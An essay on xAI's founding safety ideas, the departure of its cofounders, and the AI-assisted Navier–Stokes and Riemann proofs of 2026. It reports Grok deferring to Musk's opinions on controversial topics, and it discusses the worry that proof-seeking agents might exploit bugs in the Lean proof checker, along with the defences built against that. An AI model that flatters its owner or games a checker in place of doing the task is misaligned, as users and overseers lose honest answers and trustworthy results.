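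A less notorious fault better supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. xAI acknowledged it on 15 July in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When users asked the new Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. The Decoder found that Grok did this on controversial topics but not when asked about the best type of mango. The system prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk and called for sources representing all sides. So xAI had asked for something close to truth-seeking and got deference to its owner. It then adjusted the prompt.

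### Other safety ideas at the launch

The founders also suggested safety ideas that don't depend on a superintelligence finding people interesting. One speaker, unnamed in the transcript, said that engineers probably can't build a safe rocket without understanding how it works, and that xAI would take the same approach to AI. Such understanding would help with step 1, because developers who could read a model's goals directly would not have to guess them from its behavior. Musk took up the idea in 2026, when he told Patel that xAI was working on "debuggers" to trace a model's mistakes or deceptions to their origin, down to single neurons if necessary. He said Anthropic, a rival company, had done a good job of this.

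Kyle Kosic, who had come from OpenAI, thought the biggest danger was "monopolization by a couple of entities". He argued that training large models takes so much capital that the incentives of the companies that can afford it may not match everyone else's interests, and he saw competition as the main remedy. Musk agreed that rivals keep companies honest. He said he had been reluctant to work on AGI, but since it was going to happen anyway, he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Another competitor dilutes the power of Google and OpenAI, but it doesn't make any one system's goals safer, and it may push everyone to move faster. Musk himself had worried about a race in a 2017 tweet, reproduced by Fortune (2023), that called national competition for AI superiority the "most likely cause of WW3".

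Musk also wanted government regulation, with the regulator acting as a referee. The regulator would begin with what he called insight, or trying to understand the technology. It would then propose rules, adopt those that most parties accept, and give companies time to comply. He expected AGI around 2029 and thought a delay of six to twelve months for safety would be "not a big deal". He said regulation at Tesla and SpaceX had worked mainly by forcing engineers to think a problem through before they justified their design. By 2026 he was proposing a smaller role for government. Fortune reported that he wanted rival laboratories to review each other's most advanced models before release, with government as a last resort.

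xAI's website named one outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. TIME noted that the center had recently published a statement on AI risk signed by hundreds of scientists and other experts. His name gave xAI a link to people who took catastrophic risk seriously. But advising a company is different from endorsing its owner's theory, and the website didn't say what Hendrycks would advise on or whether anyone had to listen.

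### From checked proofs to everything else

The safety idea closest to Wu's research was the plan to move from checkable proofs to "fuzzier areas". The team member who proposed it thought one way to do this might be to train a fact-checking model on Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on Twitter, but wasn't sure that this would be enough.

In STaR and the retraining of Thor, both of which Wu had worked on, the model trains on whatever the checker accepts, so the checker's accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, of which 250 are right, and the checker accepts all the right ones. If it also rejects every wrong one, all the new training material is correct. If it accepts one wrong answer in ten, it lets in 75 wrong answers, and 23 percent of the material is false. If it accepts half the wrong answers, they outnumber the right ones by 375 to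 250. The errors that get through are the ones that best fit the checker's criteria, and the next round of training teaches the model to make more of them.

A proof assistant checks proofs almost flawlessly. For work outside mathematics, Musk answered in 2026 that "Reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket blows up. That works for much of engineering, though it's slower and more expensive than running Lean. Patel objected that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. Being good at finding truths, even perfectly checked ones, also doesn't determine what someone will use them for. Patel pointed out that Nazi and Soviet scientists had discovered new physics.

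Experiments often can't settle political and moral questions. At the launch, Musk suggested that on subjective matters an AI could give conditional answers, saying what follows if you hold a particular belief. This is a sensible idea, and such an answer resembles a theorem, which holds only under its stated assumptions. But xAI has not always stuck to it. Axios reported that in June 2025 Musk proposed using Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", deleting errors and adding what was missing, and then retraining on the result. Without an independent checker, the only test for an error would be Grok's output or its owner's judgment.

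A test by the *New York Times* shows how much Grok's answers can depend on its owner's choices. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" under the May 2025 prompt. It took a position under the July prompt, which came seven weeks later and called for politically incorrect answers.

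Wu's praise of formal mathematics at the launch fits the idea of starting from proofs. But he didn't present it as a safety measure, and none of the remarks identified as his there addresses AI risk, alignment or regulation. Joining xAI doesn't show that he accepted Musk's argument, since the founders had different reasons for joining and the ones Wu gave were about mathematics.

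## From the launch to December 2026: Wu's work at xAI, his departure and the fate of the mathematical aim

Wu worked at xAI for a little over two and a half years. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, describes him as the leader of its reasoning team. At AI companies, work on reasoning usually means training a model to write out its working, often at great length, before answering. STaR was an early method for this, so the job suited Wu. The job was also broader than mathematics, since users want chatbots to reason about code and contracts too.

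xAI's main product was Grok, which it released in November 2023, less than four months after the launch. It advertised "improved reasoning capabilities" for Grok-1.5 in March 2024. Grok 3 followed in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025, along with a more powerful version that cost $300 a month. These were the work of large teams, and it is hard to say how much of any of them was Wu's. Some of Grok's ability also came from a competitor. At a trial in April 2026, Musk said that xAI had "partly" used distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, from OpenAI's models.

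By early 2026 xAI was also building an AI video generator, chatbot "companions" and Macrohard, a project meant to simulate a software company. Nolan cites a report that the companions had attracted less use than Musk expected and had left him frustrated. Wu had joined to solve mathematics, and xAI was now rather different from the company he had described at the launch.

### The founders leave

Wu resigned on 9 February 2026, a week after SpaceX acquired xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. In his farewell post, quoted in Briefly's *Elon Musk's xAI loses another cofounder*, he thanked Musk for "believing in the mission", announced his "next chapter" and wrote that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains and redefine what's possible". The quoted lines don't include a reason for his departure.

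Jimmy Ba left the next day. Nolan called the exact reasons for the departures unclear but mentioned reported tensions over technical demands and the pace of product development. That Wednesday, Musk told staff that xAI would have four main groups: Grok and voice, video, coding, and Macrohard. None was named for reasoning or mathematics. Musk explained that the reorganization would "improve speed of execution" and had "required parting ways with some people" (Oreskovic, 2026). He didn't say which people, so it's uncertain whether the reorganization was connected to Wu's resignation.

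| Founder | Left xAI | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Wrote about the future of mathematics after AI |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm, then River AI |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Left for health reasons |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | 9 February 2026 | Announced a "next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Said he wanted to think about the "big picture" |
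| Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai | Early March 2026 | Started Epochal |
| Manuel Kroiss | By the end of March 2026 | Started Epochal with Zhang and Dai |
| Toby Pohlen, Ross Nordeen | By the end of March 2026 | |

Musk was then the only one of the original twelve still at the company. It changed its name to SpaceXAI in July and to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

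xAI's purpose had also become less clear. In February 2026 Musk was still telling Dwarkesh Patel that the mission was to understand the universe. The Decoder (2026) reported that Ba's farewell post that same month described the mission as moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. The two aims may be compatible, but a civilization could use far more energy without understanding much more about the universe.

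Epochal takes up a problem that xAI's team had raised at the launch, how to go from checkable proofs to "fuzzier areas". The company wants to train AI to forecast events. A forecast is harder to check than a proof, but its outcome eventually becomes known. If a model practices on past events with access to today's internet, it can look up what happened. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's solution, an archive that shows an AI the web as it stood at a chosen moment.

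Epochal tested the archive by running forecasting agents on 347 live questions from prediction markets, then replaying the same questions weeks later. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98, which suggests that the archive imitates the live web well but doesn't show whether the forecasts were accurate. Constantin also mentions Babuschkin's River AI, which raised $1.1 billion in August, but doesn't mention any company of Wu's.

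### AI reaches research mathematics

When Wu left xAI, AI had begun to produce new mathematics, though mostly in small steps. By late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work, but AlphaEvolve had the advantage of being a single system that could work across so many areas.

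Much bigger results came within a year. In May 2026, OpenAI refuted the unit distance conjecture, a problem about 80 years old. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July.

The Jacobian result is a useful test of Wu's ideas because it didn't need the formal half of his "hybrid approach". The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). Another polynomial map undoes this one by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²). The conjecture was that such an inverse always exists if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. To refute it, you need one map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a map, but once someone writes it down, ordinary algebra is enough to check it.

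Most great problems don't have such a convenient answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine explains that any force acting on the fluid must be smooth too, which rules out causing a blow-up with an artificially violent push. The model proved that such a blow-up can occur. The proof is long, and an error anywhere could invalidate it.

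Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that Lean, the proof assistant, played a major role. OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean, and a competing project formalized at least part of its own. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and said that they had Lean-verified proofs. Their work built on a program that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

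Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumors about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and the company's denial of all the allegations. Lean can't help settle such a dispute because it only checks whether a proof is correct, not who had the idea first.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Ten weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the problem that Musk had named at the launch.

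The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628, which is 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you are counting up to. For one million, that square root is 1,000. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. In this form, it is the claim that every point where the function equals zero lies on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

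In August, Anthropic had reported that an unreleased research version of its model Claude attempted the hypothesis and failed, but improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2 percent. This was a large increase but still far from a proof. Even 100 percent might not have been enough, because a few exceptions among infinitely many zeros don't change the percentage.

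Alpöge's proof took a different approach. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and one proof of it, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on counting the zeros of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros. If you can build one with a tenfold zero at every point you want to count, each point accounts for ten of those zeros, so there can be at most 100 points. A higher multiplicity, as mathematicians call this repetition, gives a tighter limit.

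You can detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating it, but whole numbers have no derivative and no obvious equivalent. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that the solution was a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift imitates some multiplicity. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to one million would need about 1,000 lifts.

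Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, starting with a related result that OpenAI had announced, to 16 November, so the decisive work took about six weeks. The work also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a whole family of similar functions.

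Musk's company had little to do with any of this. Anthropic rents computing power from it, but Alpöge worked for Anthropic and used Anthropic's model.

### How to check 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof was longer than all the formal mathematics that existed in 2023, by Alex Kontorovich's rough estimate.

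The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Nobody had read the whole proof; the volunteers instead went through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier for cases like this.

They first had to be sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. This is the weak point of autoformalization, but the risk here was small because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. It is also short, so people could check its meaning, which a computer can't judge, and have the computer check the rest.

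The second question was whether the code compiled, and dozens of people found that it did. For the third, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

The last question was whether the proof might exploit a bug in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, and a flaw in the kernel could make it accept a false statement. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, explains that this worry grew in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Some people wondered whether an AI agent asked for a proof might look for a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but there was a short spike in newly found bugs in Lean and other proof assistants.

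Part of the answer was to use many checkers, on the theory that they are unlikely to share a mistake. Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof, as did a second verified checker, Lean's own kernel and several programs by other people. The volunteers ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

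A human proof of the same hypothesis, from the same day, shows how much difference this makes. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours, and Masullo said it was far from ready. Alpöge's proof is hundreds of times longer, yet the community took only about a day to settle whether it was correct, without the refereeing that Kontorovich had dreaded.

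### How much of this had Wu and Szegedy expected?

The hybrid approach that Wu outlined in 2023 now looks well chosen. Language models supplied the ideas for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and Lean made it possible to trust the proofs. The Jacobian conjecture shows that a model can sometimes do without a proof assistant, but only where the answer is easy to verify by other means. The Riemann hypothesis needed both, because a proof checker cannot come up with ideas and a quarter of a million pages of unchecked argument would have convinced hardly anyone.

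It's less clear whether Szegedy was right about how AI would get this good. He had expected the gains to come from training on translated mathematics, but in these accounts Lean is used to check finished arguments. Translated mathematics may also have helped to train the models, but we can't tell from the proofs.

Szegedy predicted the timing well. 新智元's *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判：两千年英雄史彻底落幕* (2026), an article in Chinese about an essay he published that autumn, recalls that in February 2024 he proposed a bet that a superhuman AI mathematician would exist by June 2026. Whether he would have won depends on what "superhuman" means. The unit distance result came in time, but the more famous results came one to five months late. Most forecasters were much further off. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 just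 before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters don't update their numbers, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

In the essay, Szegedy compares mathematicians to explorers who climb mountains in a jungle by hand, and AI to a plane that has planted flags on summits nobody had reached. He thinks the age of the lone climber is giving way to an age of mapping the whole continent, in which mathematics becomes a foundation for all of science and technology.

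The metaphor also fits the way human understanding lags behind the proof for now, because someone flown to a summit doesn't learn the route. Alpöge hadn't mastered all the mathematics in his own proof when he released it, though he expected others to simplify it quickly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Torres quotes, thought it would take years to distill the ideas. The Riemann proof is strong evidence for Szegedy's claim at the launch that an AI this good at mathematics would really understand it, since nobody could have copied the proof from an existing text.

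### Musk's test

If Claude gets the credit for the Riemann hypothesis, it has met Musk's condition of solving at least one fundamental question. But Musk set this as a minimum requirement, so meeting it doesn't make Claude an AGI.

How much credit Claude deserves is debatable, because an expert steered it. Torres cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted this work with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. Those results are better evidence of what AI can do without an expert's guidance, although none was as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

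The questions Musk listed at the launch were mostly about physics, and the mathematics of 2026 has not answered them. Real water doesn't reach infinite speed, so even the Navier–Stokes proof shows only where the equations stop describing a fluid well, not what the fluid does instead.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, drew a more alarming conclusion. He wrote that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Ba, who had led research and safety efforts at xAI, had predicted in February that self-improving AI systems would "likely go live" within a year.

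Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much of AI research resembles mathematics. Some of it does, since a developer can measure whether a new model writes better code or solves more problems. But as Scott Alexander argued in 2023, passing tests doesn't show that a model has the goals its makers intended.
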